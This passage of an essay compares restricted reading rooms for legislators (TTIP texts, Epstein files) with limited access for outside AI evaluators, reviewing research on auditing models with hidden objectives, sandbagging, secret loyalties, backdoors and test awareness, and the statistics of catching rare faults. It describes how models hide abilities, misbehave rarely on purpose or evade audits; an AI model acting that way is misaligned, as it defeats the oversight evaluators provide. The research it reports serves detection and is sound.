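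Katja Kipping, a left-wing MP who opposed TTIP, visited on the second day. She says in *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room* that she had two hours for about 300 pages, which is 24 seconds a page if she took no notes. At a more realistic two minutes a page, she would have needed ten hours, or five visits. The common European rules didn't limit the number of visits, so she could perhaps have finished eventually.

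The texts were only in English. The room had dictionaries but no internet access, so Kipping couldn't use a translation app for the technical legal language. German MPs had asked for translations, but the EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, promised one only for the final draft. The economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said his ministry would try to provide translators for MPs who wanted them.

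Kipping also had trouble understanding what the clauses would do, and more time would not have solved that problem. Her example comes from a leaked report rather than from the reading room. The US had assured the EU that it could still introduce "science-based" regulations. But the US considered much of the EU's food-safety system unscientific, so a clever lawyer might use the same clause to attack that system. A reader who didn't know about this disagreement might conclude that European countries could go on restricting genetically modified crops, and could reread the clause many times without seeing the danger.

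Kipping wanted trade lawyers to check the wording. She couldn't bring a lawyer into the room, even one with a security clearance, or copy out a clause to show one later. Being allowed to do either would have helped her much more than a third hour of reading.

Gabriel had said that TTIP would particularly benefit small and medium-sized companies. Kipping wrote that she wasn't allowed to disclose what she had read, but that none of it supported his claim.

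This is weak evidence, because she hadn't read everything. The drafts that leaked three months later included a chapter on small and medium-sized companies. It may not have been in the room when she visited, she may have run out of time, or she may have read it and found nothing useful. She couldn't tell her readers which, and they couldn't check the drafts themselves. AI evaluators who are allowed to publish a conclusion but not the evidence leave their readers in much the same position.

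### What people could check once the texts leaked

On May 2, 2016, Greenpeace Netherlands (2016) published 248 pages of the secret documents. They included 13 of the 17 consolidated chapters and revealed the American position on these for the first time.

Two of Greenpeace's main findings were about what the texts left out. None of the chapters referred to the "General Exceptions" rule, a provision of world trade law that lets countries restrict trade to protect health or conserve natural resources. The texts also never mentioned the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act against a possible danger before the science is certain. To establish that a phrase is missing, someone has to search the whole text and know that the phrase ought to be there. Greenpeace had people who knew what to look for, as much time as they needed, and help from journalists at three German news organisations.

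Greenpeace also published an internal EU document on the progress of the talks. It recorded American negotiators saying they would need to consult their industry about some products. The European reading rooms held similar notes, so an MP might well have read a sentence like this and had to keep it secret.

The Commission disputed Greenpeace's conclusions. Agence Europe's *TTIP leaks* reports Malmström's fair objection that the consolidated texts showed each side's negotiating position, not an agreed outcome. Greenpeace also lacked several chapters, which Greenpeace Netherlands' *FAQ* lists. A missing safeguard might have appeared later in those on sustainable development or on legal and institutional issues.

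But the two sides could now argue about the actual text. Malmström pointed to a mention of the precautionary principle. Greenpeace's *TTIP leaks update* (2016) replied that the mention came from a separate EU position paper, not from the leaked chapters, which anyone could confirm. CAP Reform's *Much ado about nothing in TTIP leaks on food safety standards*, an article on a blog about European farm policy, compared the opposing claims with the leaked text on food safety and found little cause for alarm. The leak therefore gave the Commission independent support from someone with no duty of secrecy, which the reading rooms couldn't provide.

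The leak is an imperfect comparison with the reading rooms because Greenpeace was campaigning against TTIP and had far more people working on the documents than any single MP did. Some MPs may have spotted the same omissions, since their silence doesn't show that they missed them. The clearest difference is that Greenpeace could show its evidence to people who disagreed.

The security measures also made the leak harder to check. Kipping had noticed misspellings such as "andd" and "teh" in the Berlin texts and suspected that they had been planted so that officials could trace a leaked copy to its source. Such errors don't hinder an honest reader much, but a leaker who suspects them can remove them. Greenpeace retyped its documents to remove any such markers and refused to show the originals, so outsiders had to trust that it had copied them accurately, although the Commission treated the contents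 as real.

### Was a restricted room better than nothing?

The alternative to these rooms was often no access at all. In 2014, the German government admitted that it couldn't see the negotiating documents itself, von Hein reports. The US opened a reading room in its Berlin embassy in May 2015, but let in only one German MP, according to Correctiv. The US accepted rooms run by European governments on a trial basis and reserved the right to withdraw its texts if anyone leaked them. Gabriel described the result as "just a reading room". He said he would have preferred more openness and a room in the parliament building, but the Americans and the Commission had set the rules.

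Defenders of the rooms also argued that they protected negotiating positions. This argument is stronger for the Commission's notes on tactics, which the US could have used directly against the EU, than for the consolidated texts, in which each side had already seen the other's proposals. Secrecy mainly kept those proposals from the public, businesses and other countries. That can still be useful, because negotiators find it easier to make or drop an offer when people at home can't see it.

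Commission officials gave inconsistent accounts of how much the leak had revealed. The Commission's vice-president, Frans Timmermans, said that the documents contained nothing new. According to Statewatch (2016), the EU's chief negotiator, Ignacio García Bercero, told journalists that the EU's positions were already well known but that the American ones weren't necessarily.

A legislator can also make some use of secret information without publishing it. *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States*, from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), explains that access was meant to help national parliaments discuss the talks with their governments and prepare for a possible vote on the agreement. An MP who disliked a clause could press a minister about it in private or decide to vote against the whole agreement, but it would be hard to persuade other MPs or voters without telling them why.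 Leftly (2016) reports in *TTIP* that when Britain was planning its own room, the Labour MP Louise Haigh asked what the point of access was if MPs couldn't use the information in debates.

Even people who were allowed in didn't always go. By January 2016, the reading room in the American embassy in Berlin had received 37 visits in about eight months, none of them from a government minister. The inconvenience may have put people off, or some officials may not have been very interested.

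The US had a similar room for legislators during the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with countries around the Pacific. The Independent quotes Robert Smith, an NPR podcast host, describing a locked, soundproof room in the basement of the Capitol. Smith said that only senators could enter, without assistants or phones, and that they couldn't take notes. The ban on notes is the least certain of these details, but if Smith was right about it, senators had to compare clauses from one visit to the next from memory, which would be worse than anything in the European rules.

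### Four computers and 3.5 million pages

In February 2026, members of Congress began using a reading room to check whether the Justice Department had blacked out too much in its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender who died in 2019. A law passed the previous November had ordered the department to publish nearly all of the files, though it could black out certain details, such as the identities of victims.

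Members of Congress could read less redacted versions of the Epstein files at a Justice Department office on weekdays from nine to six, if they gave 24 hours' notice. Axios' *Why Congress gets to see unredacted Epstein files* (2026) reports that they could take notes but not bring electronic devices or staff. They had four computers for viewing about 3.5 million pages.

Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026), three House Democrats, wrote to the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that checking the redactions would take at least seven and a half years. Their estimate looks reasonable, since it allows a little over a minute a page if all four computers are in use during every opening hour. Members also couldn't bring printouts of the public versions to compare with those on the screen.

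A longer visit would not have shown them everything, either. Raskin and colleagues complained that thousands of pages were still redacted inside the room. The department had also held back about three million pages that it called duplicates, and members had no way to check whether they were.

### Names that two readers uncovered

Despite all this, two members who had sponsored the law together, Republican Thomas Massie and Democrat Ro Khanna, got results on the first day. After searching for about two hours, they told reporters that they had found six men whose names the department had hidden without good reason. Massie publicly identified the three documents, and the department removed some of the redactions that night. CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* describes how Khanna read all six names in the House the next day.

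Massie and Khanna had less time per page than Kipping, but unlike German MPs who read the TTIP texts, they were free to describe what they had found. The department then had to respond in public.

The result was mixed. Three days later, the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, said some of the men were "completely random people" whom the FBI had once picked for a lineup. CBS News thought he probably meant four of the six, whose names came from a list of 20 people that had no clear explanation. Massie had said the men were "likely incriminated" by being in the files, according to Lybrand's *Justice Department un-redacts more names in Epstein files after pressure from lawmakers*.

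An experienced investigator might have recognised that the 20 names and 20 photographs were a lineup, but the members had to work without their staff. Still, they could have asked what the list was before naming anyone. The department could also have checked before it revealed the names. The other two men already appeared many times elsewhere in the public files, so the discovery was smaller than it first seemed.

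Robert Garcia, who co-wrote the letter to Bondi, used the room for a narrower search, checking for missing records of FBI interviews. An index from the trial of Epstein's accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell suggested that agents had interviewed one woman four times in 2019, but ABC News found a report of only one of those interviews in the public archive. Congressional investigations followed, and the department told NPR (2026) that it would publish anything it had wrongly tagged. Garcia didn't need seven years for this search because he knew from the index which records ought to exist.

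### The log of their searches

Photographs from a House hearing on February 11 showed Bondi holding a page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". It listed documents that Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat on the committee questioning Bondi, had opened in the reading room the day before. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026), the department had told members that it would record the dates and times of their visits but hadn't mentioned their searches.

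The department said it logged all searches to prevent the release of victims' information. That is a sensible reason to keep a log, but it doesn't explain why Bondi took one to a hearing where Jayapal was about to question her. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches* (2026) points out that the department's statement didn't address this. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called the tracking inappropriate but said he was sure it was "an oversight".

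The TTIP rooms had also recorded which documents each visitor read, but visitors there signed the record themselves and knew about it beforehand. A member of Congress who expects the attorney general to see a search may hesitate to make it, and AI evaluators who work on a developer's computers have the same reason for caution.

In March, Raskin and colleagues asked for computers at the Capitol, access for selected staff and an end to the tracking. On December 1, the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would let state attorneys general and Epstein's victims sue the federal government for more records, according to AP's *House passes bill to compel the release of more Epstein records* (2026). If it becomes law, the attorneys general and victims will be able to ask a judge to order better access, as the experts' clients did in the source-code cases.

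## What do AI evaluators miss when their tools are limited?

Nobody can say how many faults code reviewers and legislators have overlooked, because the total number is unknown. AI researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it with which tools. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study to learn about people.

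An early example is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a model to reward hack, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score in training even if the developer wanted something else, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found out. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can try to label, could recover the objective.

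Three of the four teams succeeded, but the game can't show which tools made the difference, because the teams had different members as well as different tools, and each played only once. The team that failed may have lacked an essential tool or a member with the right idea. The teams couldn't swap tools and play again, because they already knew the answer. Unlike the later game that Taylor and colleagues ran, this one had no innocent models designed to look suspicious, so it couldn't show how easily the teams would have made a false accusation.

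### The 2024 case against black-box testing

Casper and colleagues had argued a year earlier that evaluators needed more than prompts and outputs. As far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading closed models then had only black-box access and limited documentation.

Casper and colleagues' main argument was that there are so many possible prompts that an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of them. Black-box testing can therefore prove that a fault exists, by triggering it, but can't prove that there are none. They added that a model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't match the real cause. An evaluator who sees only the final output also can't study the model separately from the filters around it.

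Deeper access could help evaluators in several ways. Gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the model would alter the output, let a computer search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. Fine-tuning could bring back abilities that a developer had suppressed but not removed. Interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into something people can understand, might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an evaluator might suspect that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups, that is stronger evidence against this suspicion than a long series of fair answers.

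Casper and colleagues admitted that the interpretability methods were imperfect. They also noted that gradient-based search is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can.

Others thought that testing from the outside had its own advantages. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The makers of DNA software had made a similar argument in court. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and noted that black-box results show how the system will really behave, but it did not specify when an evaluator needs more access.

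*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison assumes that the tools requiring deeper access work, an assumption researchers have since been able to test.

### Six tools and what they are for

"Deeper access" covers several tools that evaluators use to answer different questions. The table draws on proposals by Casper and colleagues, Tlaie and Farrell, and Charnock and colleagues for matching techniques to types of access.

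| Tool | What the evaluator gets | Questions it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The chance the model gave each possible next word | How close was it to a different answer? Did it train on a particular text? |
| Reasoning traces | What the model writes while working | Why did it answer this way? Did it suspect a test? |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally as it works | Is it representing something that it doesn't mention? |
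| Fine-tuning | A copy to train further | Is an ability still there under the safeguards or the pretence? |
| Versions without safeguards | A copy that doesn't refuse, or that runs without filters | What could someone do after getting past the safeguards? |
| Training data | The texts and examples the model learned from | Where did a fault come from? What should the tests look for? |

Token probabilities have the least evidence behind them, since none of the main experiments measured what they add on their own. Charnock and colleagues expect them to make results less variable, because they show directly how likely an answer was, which an evaluator would otherwise have to estimate from many runs. But they might not expose a model that hides its abilities well. Taylor and colleagues describe a team that trained one such model to copy a weaker model's probabilities as well as its words, so an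 evaluator reading those probabilities would probably have seen a weak model.

### What does fine-tuning bring out?

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested 65 versions of a small open model, each treated with one of eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge of biology while leaving everything else intact. They tried eleven ways of getting the knowledge back. Five searched for a prompt that would bring it out, and six altered the model or its internal activity.

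On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt searches. The most successful unlearning method lowered the model's score on multiple-choice biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt search raised the score to just 28%, so an evaluator who could only send prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best alteration to the model raised the score to 66%.

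The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. That is presumably too little to teach a model so much biology, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. The comparison also gave the prompt searches an advantage, because two of the five used gradients, which an evaluator with ordinary black-box access wouldn't have.

Staff at Britain's AISI then tried their own prompt method, which they kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This check is useful because real attackers will also use methods that evaluators haven't seen.

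All 65 models were derived from the same small model, so larger models may behave differently. With a closed model, fine-tuning shows that the knowledge is present, but a customer who can only send prompts may never reach it. Che and colleagues treat the higher figure as a cautious estimate because it comes from testing the model under harsher conditions than it should face in use. That seems right for a developer worried about theft of the weights or prompts nobody has thought of yet, but the figure would often overstate what today's customers could do.

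Taylor and colleagues tested fine-tuning against models that hide their abilities. In the first phase of their game, without fine-tuning, the investigators judged only one of the five models correctly. They were particularly sure about Cedar, the only model they named as fit to deploy, but it was one of the two that were hiding their abilities.

The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They repeatedly trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the investigators' confidence that it was hiding something went from 25% to 96%. The game's rules rewarded confident answers, so the exact figures don't mean much. The investigators also cleared one of the honest models.

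Oak, the other model hiding an ability, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The investigators ran out of time to train any model on those exercises and withdrew their earlier, correct accusation. A later test showed that one worked example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking. An evaluator who doesn't know which ability a model is hiding may therefore have to train it on each one separately.

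Even with fine-tuning, the investigators ended the game with only two correct verdicts out of five. They kept accusing one honest model of underperforming because fine-tuning raised its score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than proving it was there, and they recommend that developers use this kind of training before measuring dangerous abilities.

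However, this training requires a correct solution for the model to copy. The researchers took theirs from a stronger model, but evaluators of the world's most capable model would need a human expert instead. For open-ended research, there may be no agreed solution. A model that hides its abilities for its own reasons might also resist training better than these models, which needed only a password to perform normally.

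The investigators also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no hidden ability appeared, and scores on most tests got worse. This matters for developers that offer evaluators a version without safeguards instead of letting them fine-tune the model. That version can show what the model would do for a criminal who got past its refusals. It may not help Ruth, the evaluator who suspects a model of hiding its skill at finding security holes, because that model isn't refusing anything.

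### Do the tools for looking inside work?

In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the investigators' only white-box tool was a set of "probes" they had built, simple detectors that learn to recognise the internal activity of a model that is pretending to be dishonest. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, which set them off on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

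The investigators had good reason to doubt the probes, which also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options. The opposing team had deliberately trained these habits into Oak and one honest model. The investigators could see that the habits were causing false alarms, but they had no clean way to correct for them. A separate check showed that the probe for Oak didn't work at all. Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried after the game, could also have misled people. When the ordinary model that Cedar and Oak came from took the tests, the strongest pattern the autoencoders found was related to refusing unethical requests, although the model wasn't refusing anything. An evaluator who saw this pattern in a suspect model might well have taken it as evidence against that model.

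Black-box methods also caused false alarms. The investigators tried various prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether a model's score would rise suspiciously, but honest models sometimes improved as much as those that were hiding something. The investigators were 95% sure that a model called Yew was hiding something, but it was a copy of the small, trustworthy model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

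This was one game with one group of investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale, with 56 models and an AI agent as the investigator. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to confess. The agent could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

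With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58% without using the model's internals. They prompted the model to continue raw text, write the user's next message or finish an answer that someone else had begun, while a second AI model supplied varied starting points.

Tools that used the model's internals did worse than this. They helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to investigate, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models that had the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One of these tools pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, and it cut overall success to 22.3%. Models steered this way often confessed to misconduct they weren't guilty of, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

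Sometimes a tool provided a strong clue that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to the input and output formats of these problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a better agent might have understood the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and they expect some of these differences to shrink as agents improve.

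The benchmark also didn't penalize wrong guesses, since every model had a planted fault and the agent had ten tries to find it. It therefore measures how often a tool leads to the right answer, but not how often an evaluator could act on that answer with confidence.

The best tools counted as black-box, but they needed control over the raw text going into the model. The chat interface didn't allow this, so the results also don't show that a chat window is enough. A developer could grant that control without revealing anything about the weights, and in this experiment it helped more than any tool that looked inside the model.

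### When the model explains itself

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suspected that white-box tools often get credit for facts that an evaluator could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car, by a hidden rule. Some models explained their real rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and then had to predict the model's other decisions.

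When the explanations were true, no white-box tool did better than asking the model. When they were missing or false, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because gradients show which facts would change the decision if altered, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts the model was reading about.

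There is also a proven limit on how much any tool can help. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from the examples and the explanation. The tool can't improve the best possible accuracy by more than √(*I*/2). If the model has already explained its rule truthfully, *I* is close to zero, and even a perfect tool would add almost nothing.

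Some of these disappointing results may be due to the test models rather than the tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model in other ways. Many of the *Pando* models had become noticeably worse at conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that had seemed useless, improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. It shows which words a model favours partway through its computation, so it would plausibly work better on a less damaged model. But this is only a correlation, and the relationship was reversed in one of their later tests.

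For those tests, Wang and colleagues planted three medical biases. Some models were too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding the age bias.

Without these tools, the auditor's success depended heavily on the models' reasoning traces. It did much better on models that often mentioned the bias in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. These conditions favoured the auditor, because Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on which answer to pick, not on their reasoning. In contrast, Taylor and colleagues' hiders had learned to imitate a weaker model without thinking about it in words, and the investigators found nothing suspicious in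 what Cedar wrote.

Traces are also becoming less informative about the best models. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. AISI had already explored the wider problem in Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts.

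An incriminating reasoning trace is as useful as ever, since an evaluator can quote it and test whether the model acts on it. But an innocent-looking trace is weaker evidence than it was in 2025, when METR relied on such traces to judge GPT-5. If models keep writing down less of their thinking, evaluators will need other tools more, and AISI says none can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Could training data reveal a secret loyalty?

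Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician, a fault meant to be very hard to trigger. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did this in about 70% of such conversations. In similar conversations without the extreme views, it did so at most once in 40, and otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

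They then tried five black-box techniques with different amounts of prior knowledge. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what sort of conversation would trigger it. They found something only when they knew the politician's name, and even then the best technique worked in just 17% of attempts on one of the models.

Searching the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of the training conversations by how worrying they looked. The model picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, but it became less accurate as their share fell.

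A real search would probably be much harder. The researchers knew they had the right dataset, and 3% is a large share. In earlier work they cite, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of 100 documents from a modern training set would almost certainly contain none of those 250. An evaluator would need to search the whole set with an automated filter and have some idea of what to filter for.

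Lamerton and Roger didn't try any white-box tools, so their experiment can't show whether these would have detected the loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that white-box methods can often detect hidden triggers that black-box tests miss, and recommends combining them with audits of the training data. It cites Casper and colleagues and an experiment in which simple probes detected models with planted triggers. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has established whether such probes would also work on models whose training was designed to defeat detection.

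### When is black-box testing enough?

Black-box testing is enough whenever it finds the problem. If an evaluator's prompts get a model to break into a test system, the evaluator doesn't need to see the weights to know the model can do it. The same is true when a filter lets a dangerous request through. Black-box testing is also the most direct way to learn how a finished product treats its customers, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues.

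Chatting with a model can also be enough to detect behaviour that turns up often. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four of their models to withhold information from users who might harm animals, and the agent identified this in 60 of 64 runs by chatting with them. Clumsy hiding is also fairly easy to catch. In a practice round before Taylor and colleagues' main game, the two hiders had learned from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, and some of their mistakes looked deliberate. The investigators caught one hider, became suspicious of the other, and accused no honest models.

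Evaluators with limited tools can miss knowledge or behaviour that a model has, so finding nothing doesn't show that nothing is there. Che and colleagues' prompt searches missed knowledge that a few steps of fine-tuning brought back, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors found no sign of the planted loyalty until they knew which politician it favoured. This later evidence supports Casper and colleagues on this point. Developers usually want outside evaluators to confirm that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and black-box access provides the weakest support for that kind of claim.

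Interpretability has so far helped evaluators less than Casper and colleagues hoped. Most of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues tried added little, and the probes in Taylor and colleagues' game raised one correct alarm but also false ones. Access to fine-tuning and training data, which Casper and colleagues also asked for, has helped more in these experiments. If a developer offered Ruth either a month with the model's activations or permission to fine-tune a copy on security problems, she should probably choose the fine-tuning.

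## How do time limits and limits on keeping records weaken an evaluation?

Suppose the model that Ruth is testing puts a security hole in one of every 1,000 programs it writes. She can catch this without looking inside the model, but she needs to check enough programs. A developer that caps her queries or gives her only a few days limits how many she can check.

### How many runs does it take to catch a rare fault?

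Call the chance of a bad program *p*. The chance that any one program is clean is then 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* programs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so Ruth's chance of catching at least one bad program is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and 500 runs, this is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so she will probably see nothing. For a 95% chance, she needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to fall to 0.05, which means *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or 2,995 runs. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, she needs roughly 3/*p* runs.

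| How often the fault appears | Chance of catching it in 500 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 13,000 | 4% | About 39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | About 3 million |

Using the shortcut in reverse, after 500 runs without the fault, Ruth can be 95% confident only that it appears in fewer than about 3 in 500 runs, or 1 in 167.

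The third row comes from a real test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes about 52,000 prompts that put the model in invented situations where it might deceive or sabotage someone to get its way. In half of them, the model could reason at length before acting. It acted deceptively twice, both times without that reasoning, a rate of about once in 13,000 runs without it. An outside evaluator with 500 such runs would have had less than a 4% chance of seeing a deceptive action.

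The absence of deception in the 26,000 runs with reasoning doesn't show that reasoning made the model more honest. If the underlying rate of deception had been the same with reasoning as without it, there was still about a 14% chance of seeing none. The runs were also variations on a set of handmade scenarios, so they were not a random sample of what the model would meet in use.

A model could also misbehave rarely on purpose. Anthropic points out that a model that planted a backdoor in one program out of a million would probably get through testing and still do damage after release. To test whether its models could do this, the company told them how many times they would run and that 10% of the runs would be tests. A model had to output the word "BACKDOOR" at least once in the other runs and never in a test. With perfect randomness, it could succeed about 70% of the time by aiming for two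 or three backdoors across all runs. In 2025, none of the models succeeded in simulated deployments of more than 1,000 runs, but today's models might do better.

### Searching instead of sampling

These figures apply to random sampling. An evaluator who searches for a trigger is trying to raise *p* rather than *n*, which can take far fewer runs. If Ruth guesses that the model plants most of its security holes in login code, and the rate there is one in 100, she needs about 300 runs instead of 3,000. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to be secretly loyal to a politician misbehaved in about 70% of the conversations that matched the trigger. An evaluator would have a 97% chance of seeing the fault in three such conversations, but might see nothing in thousands of ordinary ones.

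Searching for failures takes fewer queries than random sampling but more thinking time, since Ruth has to study one batch of results before she can choose the next. If she guesses wrong, extra runs won't help much. A search that finds nothing doesn't tell her how rare the fault is, because the prompts she picked don't represent ordinary use. Ideally, she would do both, sampling at random to estimate how often the model fails and searching to find out how badly. Even then, as Brundage and colleagues note, the worst harm an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the harm the system could do.

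Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to word probabilities could partly make up for a low limit on runs. If the model would answer "yes" to a question once in 1,000 runs, Ruth could see that 0.1% probability in a single query. Word probabilities help much less when the model works for an hour and makes thousands of choices.

### How long do evaluators get?

Even with a generous query limit, runs take time. If each one lasts an hour and Ruth is allowed to run 20 at once, 3,000 runs take just over six days around the clock. Some evaluators have had about that long for their entire evaluation.

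Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic published the system card the following week, with AISI's findings already included. Evaluators of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Both Apollo and AISI learned something in a week. Apollo found evidence that the model deliberately underperformed when it had clues that a high score would lead to the removal of an ability. AISI found that the model remarked on being in a test in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But both called their findings preliminary. AISI warned that its numbers were useful only for comparing models, and Apollo couldn't rule out that the model had behaved honestly partly because it recognised the tests.

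Anthropic's own staff could investigate that possibility further. When they suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios, though still no more often than its predecessors. The staff had access to the model's weights and presumably more time, so it isn't clear which of the two the outside evaluators needed more.

Other evaluators have had between several weeks and no time. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 and its month with four companies' models were unusually long. Brundage and colleagues write that windows rarely exceed a few weeks and are often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Some reports don't give the length. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from US AISI, the American institute that later became CAISI, mentions only "a limited period" of access in 2024. *Anthropic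 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

For AL3, their deepest level of access, Charnock and colleagues propose more time than the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, because evaluators would be trying experimental methods and have many more documents to read. They also point out that detailed information is less useful in a short evaluation. If an evaluator has a week and the developer sends a thousand pages about its training data, the evaluator probably won't get through them.

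### Where do the days go?

Ruth, a hypothetical evaluator, gets five working days with a model. On Monday she connects her software and finds that the model has a new reasoning setting, so her usual defaults no longer get its best performance. She runs a large test overnight, but a bug in the developer's interface crashes it after six hours.

On Wednesday she notices that many of the model's failures were timeouts. The model is so large and slow that the connection closed before it could answer. If she hadn't checked, her software would have counted these as wrong answers and made the model look weaker than it was. She starts again. On Thursday the developer updates the model, so her earlier results describe a version that no longer exists, and she has to write the report on Friday.

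Ruth's week is invented, but Brundage and colleagues list all its problems among the practical obstacles evaluators face. They also mention "crushingly low" rate limits, and providers that switch to a weaker or compressed version of a model when demand is high, without telling anyone. They rely partly on their own experience and don't count how often each problem occurs, so it's hard to say how typical Ruth's week would be. All these problems are worse in a short evaluation. Two days lost to a bug are 40% of a five-day evaluation but only 10% of a 20-day one.

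Testing a model early gives evaluators more time but makes the model more likely to change before release. Charnock and colleagues list this as a drawback of long testing windows, along with possible release delays and the staff time needed for oversight. Anthropic says that the versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 it shared didn't differ significantly from the final one on the points anyone had studied. Ruth would have to trust a statement like that.

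It is better to send evaluators an early version for the long work and the final one for a shorter repeat. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that it did this with its o3 model. But evaluators still need enough time for the second round. In April 2026, AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a bit strong if AISI tested earlier versions thoroughly, but the final configuration is the one people use.

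### Does more time reveal more?

Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to uncover more hidden abilities and raise fewer false alarms. This is very plausible, but they don't measure it. The closest evidence, from the sandbagging game by Taylor and colleagues, is ambiguous because the investigators got 80 extra hours and permission to fine-tune at the same time. Oak, a model that was hiding its abilities, is a better example of how a deadline can limit an evaluation, because the investigators ran out of time to train it on hacking exercises.

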